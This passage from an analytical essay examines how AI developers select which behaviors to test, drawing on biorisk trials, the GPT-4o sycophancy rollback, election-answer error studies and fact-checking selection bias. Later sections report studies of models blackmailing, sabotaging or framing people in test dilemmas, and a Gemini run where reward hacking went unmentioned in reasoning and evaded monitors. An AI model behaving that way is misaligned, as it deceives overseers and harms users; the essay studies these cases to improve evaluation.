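But the trial doesn't rule out that AI helped. The researchers chose the number of participants expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and those with AI succeeded about six days earlier. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps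 the researchers tracked. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, concludes with some confidence that AI did not have a large effect on the core tasks.

Other laboratory evidence is more worrying. The UK's AI Security Institute found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with an AI model's help, and that models are much better than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting experiments, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Measuring how much of that success is due to AI requires knowing how many novices would have succeeded without it. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, more than half of the internet group grew the cells successfully. The models in that trial are well over a year old, and the researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case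 estimate.

Biological risk and persuasion both have convenient tests, and for both the link from the test to a catastrophe is uncertain, so these studies complicate the idea that only biological risk is measurable. OpenAI handles this uncertainty cautiously once a risk is on its list. It says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold, even without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. Poor measurement can therefore lead to stronger safeguards for a listed risk, even though it is a reason to leave a candidate risk off the list.

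### Hard to measure, or a low priority?

The most detailed evidence on which subjects developers leave out comes from *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 sources published afterward, 211 of them entirely by outsiders. It looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, privacy, environmental costs, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Some of these are not model behaviors, but developers face similar choices about whether to study them.

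The researchers scored the detail of each report from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (an evaluation described well enough to understand and put in context). Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside studies averaged 2.64. Part of this gap arises because the researchers searched for outside studies on these particular subjects but included developers' release reports even if they covered none of them. The scores also reflect how fully each test was reported, not the quality of the test.

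Of the subjects covered, sensitive content received the most consistent attention. One developer told the researchers that it is easier to define and measure than the others, and another interviewee said that companies worry about offensive output because it can damage their reputation. Working conditions appeared in only 8% of the developers' reports, or about 15 of the 186. Outsiders could do little to fill this gap, because only the developer knows whom it hired and on what terms.

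Developers don't omit risks from their reports only because they are hard to measure. Reuel and colleagues attribute the sparse reporting on privacy and working conditions largely to a lack of reliable methods. But developers used to report environmental costs quite often, and this fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although nothing had made energy use harder to measure. One interviewee said that the environment had become a "touchy subject" and companies preferred to report nothing. Another said that bias was not a priority in the current political climate. When a report leaves something out, an outsider can't tell from the report whether the developer was unable to measure it or chose not to.

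Microsoft's AI red team concluded from its product tests that some harms are widespread but hard to measure. Testers can usually tell whether an intruder can break into a system, but even careful ones can disagree about whether an answer demeans someone, because that may depend on who reads it and where. A team that requires a clear score will tend to find break-ins and miss demeaning answers, even if the demeaning answers are much more common.

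Manipulation is not one of the seven subjects Reuel and colleagues studied. They also left out evaluations by organizations such as METR and Apollo Research, which mostly concern other kinds of risk, so their figures describe testing for social impacts, not safety testing as a whole.

### Why a bad test can be worse than none

There is still a good case for requiring a valid test, because a test that doesn't track the harm costs as much as one that does. If a team spent $177,000 on 96,000 runs of a poor manipulation test, using the figures from the file-deletion example, it would have that much less to spend on behaviors it could measure.

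The result could also mislead people. Suppose that one in five models of some kind is dangerously manipulative, and a team believes its test passes 90% of the harmless models but only 10% of the dangerous ones. When a model passes, the team will think the chance that it is dangerous has dropped from 20% to about 3%. But if the test is unrelated to manipulation and passes 90% of the dangerous models too, the chance is still 20%. The team may then relax its safeguards or stop looking for manipulation, which it might not have done without the test.

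Reuel and colleagues want more reporting, but they warn that publicizing gaps could encourage superficial compliance, and that a test built on a narrow idea of harm can hide effects on particular groups. If a law required every developer to report a manipulation score by next month, we would probably learn little about manipulation from the scores.

However, this justifies rejecting a bad test, not dropping the risk. A developer with no valid test can restrict or monitor its product, and can also pay someone to develop a better test. OpenAI takes this approach to nuclear risk, at least on paper, since the research list commits the company to further work. Google DeepMind (2025) went further with harmful manipulation by adding it to its main framework while promising more research on how to measure it.

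### Paying for better measurement

Good measurement can be slow and expensive. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that such experiments can take months to plan and run. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 153 people attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, a total of about 22,600 hours, or more than ten years of full-time work. The trial was still too small to settle its main question, because at the success rates they observed, it would have needed roughly 600 people to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, developers had released newer models.

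A developer can't run a laboratory trial for every release, but one trial can show how far to trust the cheap written tests it runs each time, and a later trial can check whether the relationship still holds. Trials can also produce better measures. Hong and colleagues learned more from counting the steps participants completed than from counting the participants who finished, and future trials could count steps from the start. Developers can also share the cost. One of the trial's funders was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members would all benefit from the results.

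Such research is worthwhile only if its result could change a decision. In the invented example, slow political influence does between 1 and 1,000 units of harm a year, while harmful flattery does 500. A study that narrowed the range to between 1 and 10 would justify setting political influence aside, and one that narrowed it to between 600 and 1,000 would move it above flattery. A study that narrowed it only to between 1 and 800 would be expensive and would not change the team's decision. Researchers studying political influence would probably have to follow people for months to find out whether their opinions changed and whether they acted differently as a result, and the range could easily still be wide afterward.

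Research funding would also do little to close some of the other gaps. Work on nuclear risk depends on access to classified information. Environmental reporting mainly needs companies willing to publish. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often happen only when they help sell the product, affect the business directly or regulators require them.

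## Which harms do rankings by severity and reach overlook?

Some behaviors are easy to measure but rank too low for anyone to test. A team that ranks by severity and reach usually scores each occasion separately and gives every user and date equal weight. This can hide harms that are trivial each time, build up slowly in one person, fall on a small group, or matter only in certain weeks.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

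OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April 2025, when it released the overly flattering update that it soon withdrew. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a new version of the model went through four kinds of check before release:

- Automated evaluations scored it on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.
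- Experienced staff spent time talking to it, which the company informally calls "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations looked mainly for direct harm by malicious users, and at answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. For the most advanced models, they included checks for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI looked at their ratings and how they used it.

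OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a release. The company also tested for some kinds of misbehavior by the model itself, such as deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a launch. Flattery needs no malicious user and rarely does much damage in a single conversation, so the evaluations that could block a release didn't cover it.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score that makes some kinds of answer more likely during training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse. The new version praised people too much, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and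 urged them to act on impulse.

Before release, the automated scores were good and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI released the model because it gave the positive results more weight than a few testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

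A bigger A/B test would probably not have helped. The test measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery, so more data could have made OpenAI more confident in a bad decision.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update had seriously harmed one in 100,000 of them, that would have been 5,000 people. Neither of OpenAI's accounts includes an estimate of the real number.

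Besides adding tests for sycophancy, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was an indirect measure or the testers' judgment. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even subtle updates. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had made measurability a condition for the tracked categories in its *Preparedness Framework*, but for everyday behavior it was now promising to act on evidence it could not fully quantify.

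### Harm that builds up

In its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up records how someone felt about one answer, so it doesn't measure how 200 such answers might affect that person.

Fact-checkers can partly account for harm that builds up across many posts by asking which larger story a claim supports, as in the "fragmentation" part of the FABLE framework. Sehat and colleagues point out that judging harm may mean evaluating several incidents over time. One post accusing one clinic of hiding a side effect may do little damage, but the fortieth such post may persuade someone to stop seeing doctors. Fact-checkers can at least find many of these posts, but when a chatbot repeatedly encourages a mistaken belief, every instance may be in one user's private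 conversations.

A simple calculation of expected harm can miss harm that builds up through repeated exposure, because it multiplies the number of occasions by a fixed chance of harm. It gives the same result for 50 million flattering answers whether they go to 50 million people or to 100,000 people who get 500 each, though some of the 100,000 may stop asking friends or doctors for a second opinion. A test of one question and one answer can't distinguish these cases either, so testers would have to simulate long relationships, with the model's memory of earlier chats switched on. OpenAI saw some cases in which memory made the effects of sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

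A person who gradually comes to depend on a chatbot suffers no sudden injury and might recover, so this kind of harm would be unlikely to qualify as one of OpenAI's tracked categories.

The evidence on emotional reliance and delusion includes both observations and accusations. OpenAI reported in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and admitted that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work. It also said that sycophantic behavior could raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behavior. This suggests that people's use of the product changed and that the danger is plausible, but OpenAI did not measure how many users became dependent or ill.

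Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, October 2026). The complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. The filings alone do not establish that these allegations are true. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

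Even a full transcript of a chatbot's conversations with someone who later became delusional could not show what would have happened to that person without the chatbot. Among hundreds of millions of users, many would have had a mental health crisis anyway. To estimate the chatbot's effect, researchers would have to compare similar people who used it more and less, or who used different versions of it. The GPT-4o update gave a huge number of people a more flattering model, but only for a few days, which is too short to reveal a harm that takes months to develop.

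### Small groups and minority languages

Ranking harms by reach favors those that affect the most people. Before 2023, the American fact-checking site Snopes said it wrote about whatever the most readers were asking about. *Diverse, but Divisive* (Neumann, Lee and colleagues, 2024) observes that this rule serves majority interests and may neglect harm to minorities.

To find out how large such an effect could be, Neumann and Wolczynski (*Does AI-Assisted Fact-Checking Disproportionately Benefit Majority Groups Online?*, 2023) simulated how true and false claims spread through a real network of Twitter followers. They used three communities: a majority with about 75% of the accounts, a minority, and a small group of experts. The claims covered two topics, one more important to the majority and the other to the minority. These could be labor laws for American citizens and for immigrants.

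An AI model ranked the claims by how widely they were likely to spread and how much people would think they needed checking. Simulated fact-checkers then checked the claims it recommended, and any they found false disappeared from the network. Neumann and Wolczynski ran the experiment ten times, each time on a random 15% of the accounts. They measured the benefit to each community by how much fact-checking improved its members' beliefs, giving more weight to topics that mattered to those members.

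| What varied | Method | Majority's benefit | Minority's benefit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that fact-checkers chose | Top-ranked overall | 0.035 | 0.018 | 1.94 |
| Claims that fact-checkers chose | Top-ranked on each topic | 0.029 | 0.022 | 1.32 |
| Claims used to train the AI model | Most viral overall | 0.024 | 0.018 | 1.33 |
| Claims used to train the AI model | Most viral in each community | 0.041 | 0.022 | 1.86 |

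When fact-checkers took the top-ranked claims, the majority benefited almost twice as much as the minority. Dividing the checks equally between the topics narrowed the gap but reduced the average benefit across the network by about a sixth, from 0.030 to 0.025.

Training the model on equal numbers of claims from each community helped both communities but helped the majority far more, so the gap grew. A team that looked only at the ratio would call one change a success and the other a failure, although both raised the minority's benefit from 0.018 to 0.022.

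Neumann and Wolczynski say their results can help rank the effects of different methods, but are not estimates of what would happen on a real platform. Some of the gap comes from their assumption that the two communities care about different topics. If everyone cared equally about both topics, it would matter much less which one the fact-checkers favored.

Language is one of the easier group differences to test. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, asked six models about voting in ten American states, in English and Spanish. For each state, they wrote 15 ordinary questions, such as how to register, and five leading questions based on false or misleading claims about elections. They asked each model every question once in each language, which produced 2,400 answers.

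On the ordinary questions, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. Every model did worse in Spanish. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 89% to 82%, and Meta's Muse Spark from 61% to 38%. Many of the weaker Spanish answers were basically correct but left out a detail or exception that a voter would need. The share of answers that were outdated or plainly wrong was 12% in English and 18% in Spanish.

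The models rejected false claims in the leading questions at similar rates in English and Spanish, but a gap appeared on routine questions about deadlines and documents. A safety team that tested only for election misinformation, the more alarming danger, would therefore have found little difference between the two languages.

A ranking by total errors could still put the Spanish problem last. Suppose people ask 1,000 questions in English and 100 in Spanish. At the rates above, they would get 120 outdated or wrong answers in English and 18 in Spanish, even though a Spanish question is 1.5 times as likely to get such an answer. Comparing error rates by language would reveal the problem.

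de la Fuente and colleagues caution that small differences between models may mean little, since they ran each question only once. They also chose states where election rules had changed or were in dispute, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be across the whole country. The study covers only one subject and two widely spoken languages, and a model may do much worse in languages with less text to learn from.

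### Wrong answers before an election

Voting rules in the United States differ among the 50 states and thousands of local jurisdictions, and details change with every election. States United's *AI and Elections* explains that a chatbot relying on an outdated source can cause someone to miss a deadline or go to the wrong polling place. In the June 2026 test by de la Fuente and colleagues, Muse Spark twice gave the date of the coming election as November 4 instead of November 3. Anyone who relied on that answer would have arrived a day late.

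Annual figures for wrong answers about voting are misleading because, for most of the year, few people ask and those who get a wrong answer have time to correct it. Suppose people ask at a steady rate all year, and one in 1,000 of those who get a wrong answer in the last two weeks before an election loses their vote as a result, while wrong answers at other times do no harm. Averaged over the year, the chance that a wrong answer does harm is 26 times lower, about one in 26,000. If questions rise sharply just before an election, as they probably do, an estimate based on an ordinary month will be even further off.

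Before the November 2026 elections, the American nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a much larger test, which analyzed 151,872 answers from seven AI products, covering 63 closely fought races (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). NPR reported in November that 14% of October's answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

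According to NPR, Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used Claude's developer interface instead of the one ordinary users see. The choice of interface can make a real difference to results, and de la Fuente and colleagues give a similar warning about their own. But the nonprofit says it got comparable results on Claude's web interface, so any missing safeguards probably don't explain most of the errors. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

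Developers had known about this weakness for more than two years. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that about half of the chatbot answers in an early 2024 test were inaccurate. Soon afterward, Anthropic announced a trial in which Claude would direct people with election questions to a voting information site. Anthropic said it did not train its model often enough to provide real-time information about specific elections.

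The date of a test largely determines how useful it is. Developers had more than four months to act on errors found in June. The nonprofit published its October analysis eight days before the election, after the registration deadline had passed in many states. Because election dates are known years in advance, a team can schedule tests and safeguards around them. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a partnership to show American users reliable information about registration and polling places starting that autumn. A team can't plan this way for an earthquake or an epidemic, and wrong advice may also be most dangerous during such events.

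Chatbots may affect voters less overall than these error rates suggest. AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a study of people in Britain, finds that worries about chatbots and elections may be somewhat exaggerated. But the study tested knowledge of political issues, and someone who knows a lot about tax policy can still miss the deadline to register to vote.

### Who scores the harm?

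A severity score also depends on who assigns it. Gillespie and colleagues write that many social media companies first relied on their own engineers and other employees to judge harmful content. Some harms seemed obvious to them, but they often underestimated those faced by women, marginalized racial and ethnic groups, and people with stigmatized sexual or gender identities. AI red teams could repeat this mistake. OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and most had backgrounds in cybersecurity or in trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online platforms.

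Neumann and colleagues studied whether an AI model reflects men's and women's views of harm equally well. They asked 27 American crowd workers to rate, from 1 to 6, how likely each of 160 claims was to harm some demographic groups more than others. Men provided about two-thirds of the ratings. The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, the same question.

On most topics, the model's ratings were about as close to women's as to men's. The clearest exception was claims about abortion, where its ratings were closer to men's. After the researchers adjusted for different uses of the scale, the model's average squared difference was 0.86 from men's ratings and 2.16 from women's. A second wording of the question gave a similar gap. False claims about abortion also affect women most directly.

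Telling the model to answer as a man or as a woman did not solve the problem. The model then exaggerated the differences between men and women, even on subjects such as health and the weather, where the researchers had expected little disagreement.

This is weak evidence about men and women in general. The statistical test accounted for variation among the ratings, but not for the fact that they all came from the same 27 people. Newer models may also behave differently.

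Averaging can hide a disagreement even when the panel includes people the behavior affects. Suppose ten people rate the severity of a behavior from 1 to 6. Eight give it a 2, and the two who belong to the affected group give it a 6, for an average of 2.8. If all ten give a second behavior a 3, the second behavior ranks higher. A team that also looked at the range of scores, or at the affected group's average, would notice the first behavior and could ask those two people what the others had missed.

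Choosing raters who know the subject may also help. In Neumann and Wolczynski's simulation, the minority's benefit was 0.010 when randomly chosen users decided which training claims needed checking, 0.017 when each community supplied an equal number of raters, and 0.032 when the raters came from the community that knew most about the topic. The simulation assumed that the experts really were better informed, which partly explains their advantage. A team first has to find out who the experts are. For a behavior that affects a small group, they may be members of that group rather than people with formal qualifications.

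### The case for putting severity first

The main defense of ranking by severity is that nobody can undo a catastrophe such as an epidemic, whereas a developer can usually correct a common problem, such as flattery, after people notice it. A behavior that occurs once in 10,000 conversations will occur about 100 times in a million, so the developer of a popular product may soon hear about it. On this view, a team should spend its limited time before release on dangers that could cause irreversible harm if they were discovered later.

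OpenAI similarly says that it tests extensively for known severe risks before launch, and that real-world use helps it spot subtler problems, such as changes in tone. The GPT-4o episode partly supports this, because OpenAI recognized the problem within two days of completing the release and was restoring the old version a day later.

But the problem was unusually obvious. Users in the A/B test had liked the model, so a slightly less flattering version might have stayed in use for months. Emotional reliance may be even harder to notice, since it doesn't begin on a particular day.

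Harm to a small group can disappear in a company's overall figures. If 1% of users speak a certain language and complain as often as everyone else, the total will rise by only 1% when their complaints double. Many of these users may not complain at all, especially if they don't know the answers are better in English.

A developer also can't correct copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

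Finally, a harm can be irreversible without being catastrophic. If a chatbot gives someone the wrong voter registration deadline and that person misses the real one, they can't vote in that election, even if the developer fixes the error the next day.

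## Do the results of targeted tests show how risky a model is overall?

Whichever criteria a team uses, it tests only the behaviors it had some reason to choose. The results are good evidence about those behaviors but a poor guide to everything else the model does. Treating items chosen for a reason as typical of all items is an error called selection bias. People who read fact-checks often make this error, and people have argued about what politicians' ratings mean since at least 2009.

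### What a politician's ratings show

PolitiFact rates each statement on a six-point scale that runs from True to "Pants on Fire", and its website adds up the ratings for each politician. Adair once compared these totals to the career statistics on the back of a baseball card, according to Smart Politics, a University of Minnesota blog. But a batting average covers all of a player's at-bats, while PolitiFact's staff pick statements that seem important or sound wrong, and nobody keeps a record of the rest.

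In a 2011 article for Smart Politics, the political scientist Eric Ostermeier counted 511 statements that PolitiFact had rated over 13 months. These included 191 statements by current and former Republican officeholders and 179 by Democratic ones. PolitiFact rated 39% of the Republican statements False or Pants on Fire, compared with 12% of the Democratic ones. Ostermeier suspected that PolitiFact was targeting Republicans. Two years earlier, another political scientist, John Sides, had found almost the same three-to-one ratio in a few dozen ratings of claims about health care reform. He concluded that opponents of the reform had been more dishonest than its supporters.

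The ratio is consistent with both explanations. Suppose two politicians each make 1,000 checkable statements and get 100 of them wrong, but the first politician's errors are outlandish and the second's are dull and plausible. A fact-checker who checks the 20 most dubious-sounding statements from each might find 15 false ones from the first and 5 from the second. The fact-checker would rate the first politician 75% false and the second 25% false, although each is wrong 10% of the time.

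Journalism professor Lucas Graves wrote in the Columbia Journalism Review that the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker column had also given Republican statements its worst rating at twice the rate of Democratic ones, although the parties' average ratings differed only slightly. Because both organizations show a gap in the worst ratings, a quirk of PolitiFact's staff is a somewhat less likely explanation. However, both rely on journalists' sense of what is newsworthy, so they could share a bias.

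Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans*, studied whom PolitiFact checks, a question that data can settle more easily than other parts of the dispute. Earlier research had often looked only at politicians who had been fact-checked. Greene and colleagues counted PolitiFact's checks of every member of Congress from 2018 to 2021, including members it had not checked.

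The researchers found that 20% of members received 90% of the checks, and most received none. Senator Bernie Sanders received more than all the members from 22 states combined. Party leaders received about two more checks a year than other members, after the researchers accounted for party, media coverage, social media activity and several other factors. Members with more news coverage also received more checks.

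Party made little difference. Republicans got an estimated 0.03 more checks a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.16 more. Because the average member got only 0.38 checks a year, a moderate difference between the parties is still possible, but not one close to the difference between leaders and other members.

This doesn't resolve Ostermeier's complaint, because his own count of statements was nearly even too. PolitiFact could check both parties equally often and still choose the more dubious statements from one of them. To rule this out, someone would have to compare the statements PolitiFact checked with those it passed over.

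Graves thought people could still draw cautious conclusions from the ratings. Fact-checkers are drawn to flagrant falsehoods, so a politician who makes many of them will probably stand out. About 60% of PolitiFact's 59 ratings of Michele Bachmann, a Republican representative, were False or Pants on Fire. That record is evidence that she made a lot of false statements, but not that 60% of everything she said was false.

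The same caution applies to AI models. If outside researchers mostly test the best-known models, those models will probably have the longest public lists of failures. A little-known model may have no published failures only because no one has tested it.

### Twenty found, twenty fixed

An invented example shows how far the results of targeted tests can mislead. A safety team has a list of 1,000 behaviors, each of which the model would pass or fail. The team tests the 50 it most suspects, and the model fails 20. The developer fixes all 20 and announces "20 found, 20 fixed".

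The 50 tested behaviors are not typical of all 1,000, because the team chose them for looking bad. Many readers will mistakenly treat them as typical and conclude that the model now has few problems. A more suspicious reader might make the same mistake and assume that the model fails on 40% of all 1,000 behaviors because it failed 40% of the tests.

Now suppose the team picks another 50 behaviors at random from the remaining 950, and the model fails on two. That 4% failure rate implies about 38 failures among the 950 and 58 on the whole list. The estimate is rough because it rests on only two failures. The 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 0.5% to 13.7%, or roughly 5 to 130 of the 950 behaviors.

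| Conclusion drawn from | Failing behaviors before the 20 fixes | After the 20 fixes |
|---|---|---|
| "20 found, 20 fixed" | 20 | 0 |
| The 40% failure rate in the targeted tests | 400 | 380 |
| Targeted tests plus the random sample | About 58 (25 to 150) | About 38 (5 to 130) |

The best estimate is that the developer has fixed about a third of the failing behaviors, with an interval from 13% to 80%. The developer could not have estimated this range without the random sample.

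Even if the random sample of 50 had contained no failures, the model could still have failed on about 6% of the 950 behaviors, or 57 of them. At that rate, a random 50 would include no failures a little less than 5% of the time, so by the usual 95% standard, a clean result rules out only rates much above 6%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. When a run of tests finds no failures, 3 divided by the number of tests gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably likely.

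Targeted testing is much better than random testing at finding problems. In the example, it found 20 failures, while the same number of random tests found two. It may also find the worst failures. Suppose each of the 20 would have done 100 units of harm a year and each of the other 38 would do one unit. Fixing the 20 would then remove 2,000 of 2,038 units, or 98% of the expected harm. In that case, "20 found, 20 fixed" would fairly describe the risk, even though most of the failing behaviors remain.

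But this works only if the team's suspicions are a good guide to harm. Suppose one of the remaining 38 behaviors would do 10,000 units of harm a year. A random sample of 50 out of 950 behaviors has only about a 5% chance of including it. A team can use random tests to estimate how common failures are outside its list of suspected behaviors, but they are a poor way to find a single disastrous one.

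### When past findings direct the next tests

A team's results also affect what it tests next. Holan (2018), in *PolitiFact is not biased*, explained that PolitiFact generally checks politicians and parties more often if they keep getting things wrong. This makes sense for an organization that wants to correct errors, but the people with the most False ratings then attract more checks, which can add to their False ratings even if they have become no less accurate.

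Suppose a safety team ran 90 tests on hacking and 10 on flattery last year, and the model failed 10% of the tests in each area, which gave nine failures in hacking and one in flattery. If the team divides this year's 100 tests in proportion to those failures, it will again run 90 on hacking and 10 on flattery, and it will probably find about nine and one again. Hacking will seem to be the bigger problem because the team tested it more, even though the failure rates show that the model fails equally often in both areas.

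*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes this problem mathematically for software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police. Its model is an urn containing balls of two colors, one for each neighborhood. Each day, an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the neighborhood of that color. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that color goes into the urn, which makes future patrols of that neighborhood more likely.

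If the two neighborhoods have the same crime rate, the urn's long-run mix of colors depends on chance and on the balls it started with, so it doesn't reliably show that the rates are equal. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes to the second neighborhood every day. Ensign and colleagues also simulated patrols in two neighborhoods, using data from Oakland, California. Patrols in proportion to estimated crime would have spent 56.7% of their time in the neighborhood with more crime, but under the model they ended up spending all of it there.

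A safety team's initial mix of tests probably matters more than the eventual runaway. In the simplest version of the model, with rates of 10% and 11%, the number of recorded crimes has to grow about 2,000-fold before the first neighborhood's patrols fall by half relative to the second's. No safety team will run that many rounds of tests. But if one area fails twice as often as the other, the same shift takes only about a fourfold increase. A team that began with mostly hacking tests, perhaps because it hired hackers first, could keep that emphasis for years without any evidence that it was justified.

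Ensign and colleagues found that crimes reported by residents weaken the feedback in the policing model but don't remove it. Users' complaints could provide similar outside information about an AI model. Suppose two neighborhoods have crime rates of 5% and 10%, and reported crimes count as much as those that patrols discover. If patrols were proportional to crime, the neighborhood with less crime would get a third of them. The researchers' formula gives it about 27%, compared with none in the long run if only discovered crimes counted.

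That calculation assumes residents report crime in each neighborhood at its true rate, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is often false. Complaints about AI models are probably uneven too. People notice when an agent deletes their files, but many people like being flattered. Complaints would therefore do more to correct a shortage of tests for file deletion than a shortage of tests for flattery.

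A safety team also differs from the police in the model because the AI's developer can fix the failures the team finds, so failures should become rarer in the areas it tests most. If the team looks only at new failures, it will then shift toward other areas. But if it retests every past failure before each release, its list of tests will keep growing in the areas it already knows.

AI tools that help choose what to test could make the loop harder to notice. Greene and colleagues warn that biases in fact-checkers' choices could carry over into automated systems built on their work. If a developer trains a tool on past fact-checks and labels everything else "not worth checking", the tool will learn to skip the kinds of claim that fact-checkers skipped. But a claim may have gone unchecked because nobody noticed it, the speaker was obscure or the evidence was unavailable. A tool that learns to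 suggest tests from a safety team's past reports has the same problem, because a behavior isn't necessarily unimportant just because it's missing from those reports.

### What happens after a developer fixes the failures

A failed test can be a useful warning that the model may also fail in similar situations nobody has tested. If a developer then fixes the failure, the model may pass the test but still have the wider problem.

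In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic. Earlier tests had given models fictional dilemmas where they could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, did something of this kind 22% of the time. The researchers trained versions of it on about 10,000 similar situations in which an AI resisted the temptation, and the rate fell to 15%. Adding careful ethical reasoning to the example answers reduced it to about 3%, and using roughly three times as much of this training reduced it to about 1%.

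The training did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations, though someone who saw only these scores would think Anthropic had almost solved the problem. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment" without doing much to reduce the misalignment itself.

Anthropic had used such training on two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

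But training can also improve tested and untested behavior together. Kutasov and colleagues also trained Sonnet 4 to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas. These conversations were quite different from the tests, in which the AI itself had to act. The rate of misbehavior in the tests fell just as far, with about one twenty-eighth as much training text, and this version also did better in a broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues think it is still sensible to train on cases like the test to fix narrow faults, such as a particular trick that gets past a model's safeguards.

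In the example of 1,000 behaviors, a developer that trained the model on the 20 failed tests would probably see it pass all 20 next time. The other 38 or so failures would remain if the fixes were narrow, but some would also disappear if the fixes were broad. The developer couldn't find out which had happened by repeating the same 20 tests. It would need results for behaviors it had kept out of the training.

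Fixes can also hide a behavior that is still happening. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety teams read it for signs of misbehavior.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, found that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. But features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

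Suppose a model takes 1,000 shortcuts at the beginning of training and 1,000 at the end, and a monitor catches exactly the ones the model mentions. With Google's percentages, the monitor would catch 888 at the beginning and 636 at the end. The safety team would see 28% fewer shortcuts, although the model was taking just as many as before.

In a similar run without the penalty on written reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change. But the run was small and not part of any model Google released, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere. Google gives the result as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

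### Sampling and weighting the rest

A team can estimate how common failures are across its whole list if it tests some behaviors at random. In the example, the team would sample the 50 suspects and the other 950 behaviors separately, as what statisticians call strata. However many of the 950 it can test, the team should choose them at random, after the developer has finished training the model. If it chose them earlier, the developer could fix only those behaviors.

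Greene and colleagues suggest something similar for fact-checkers. In addition to their usual checks, they could check claims by a random sample of representatives from different states and levels of seniority. Readers could then use the random checks to compare politicians, while the usual checks would still cover the most newsworthy claims.

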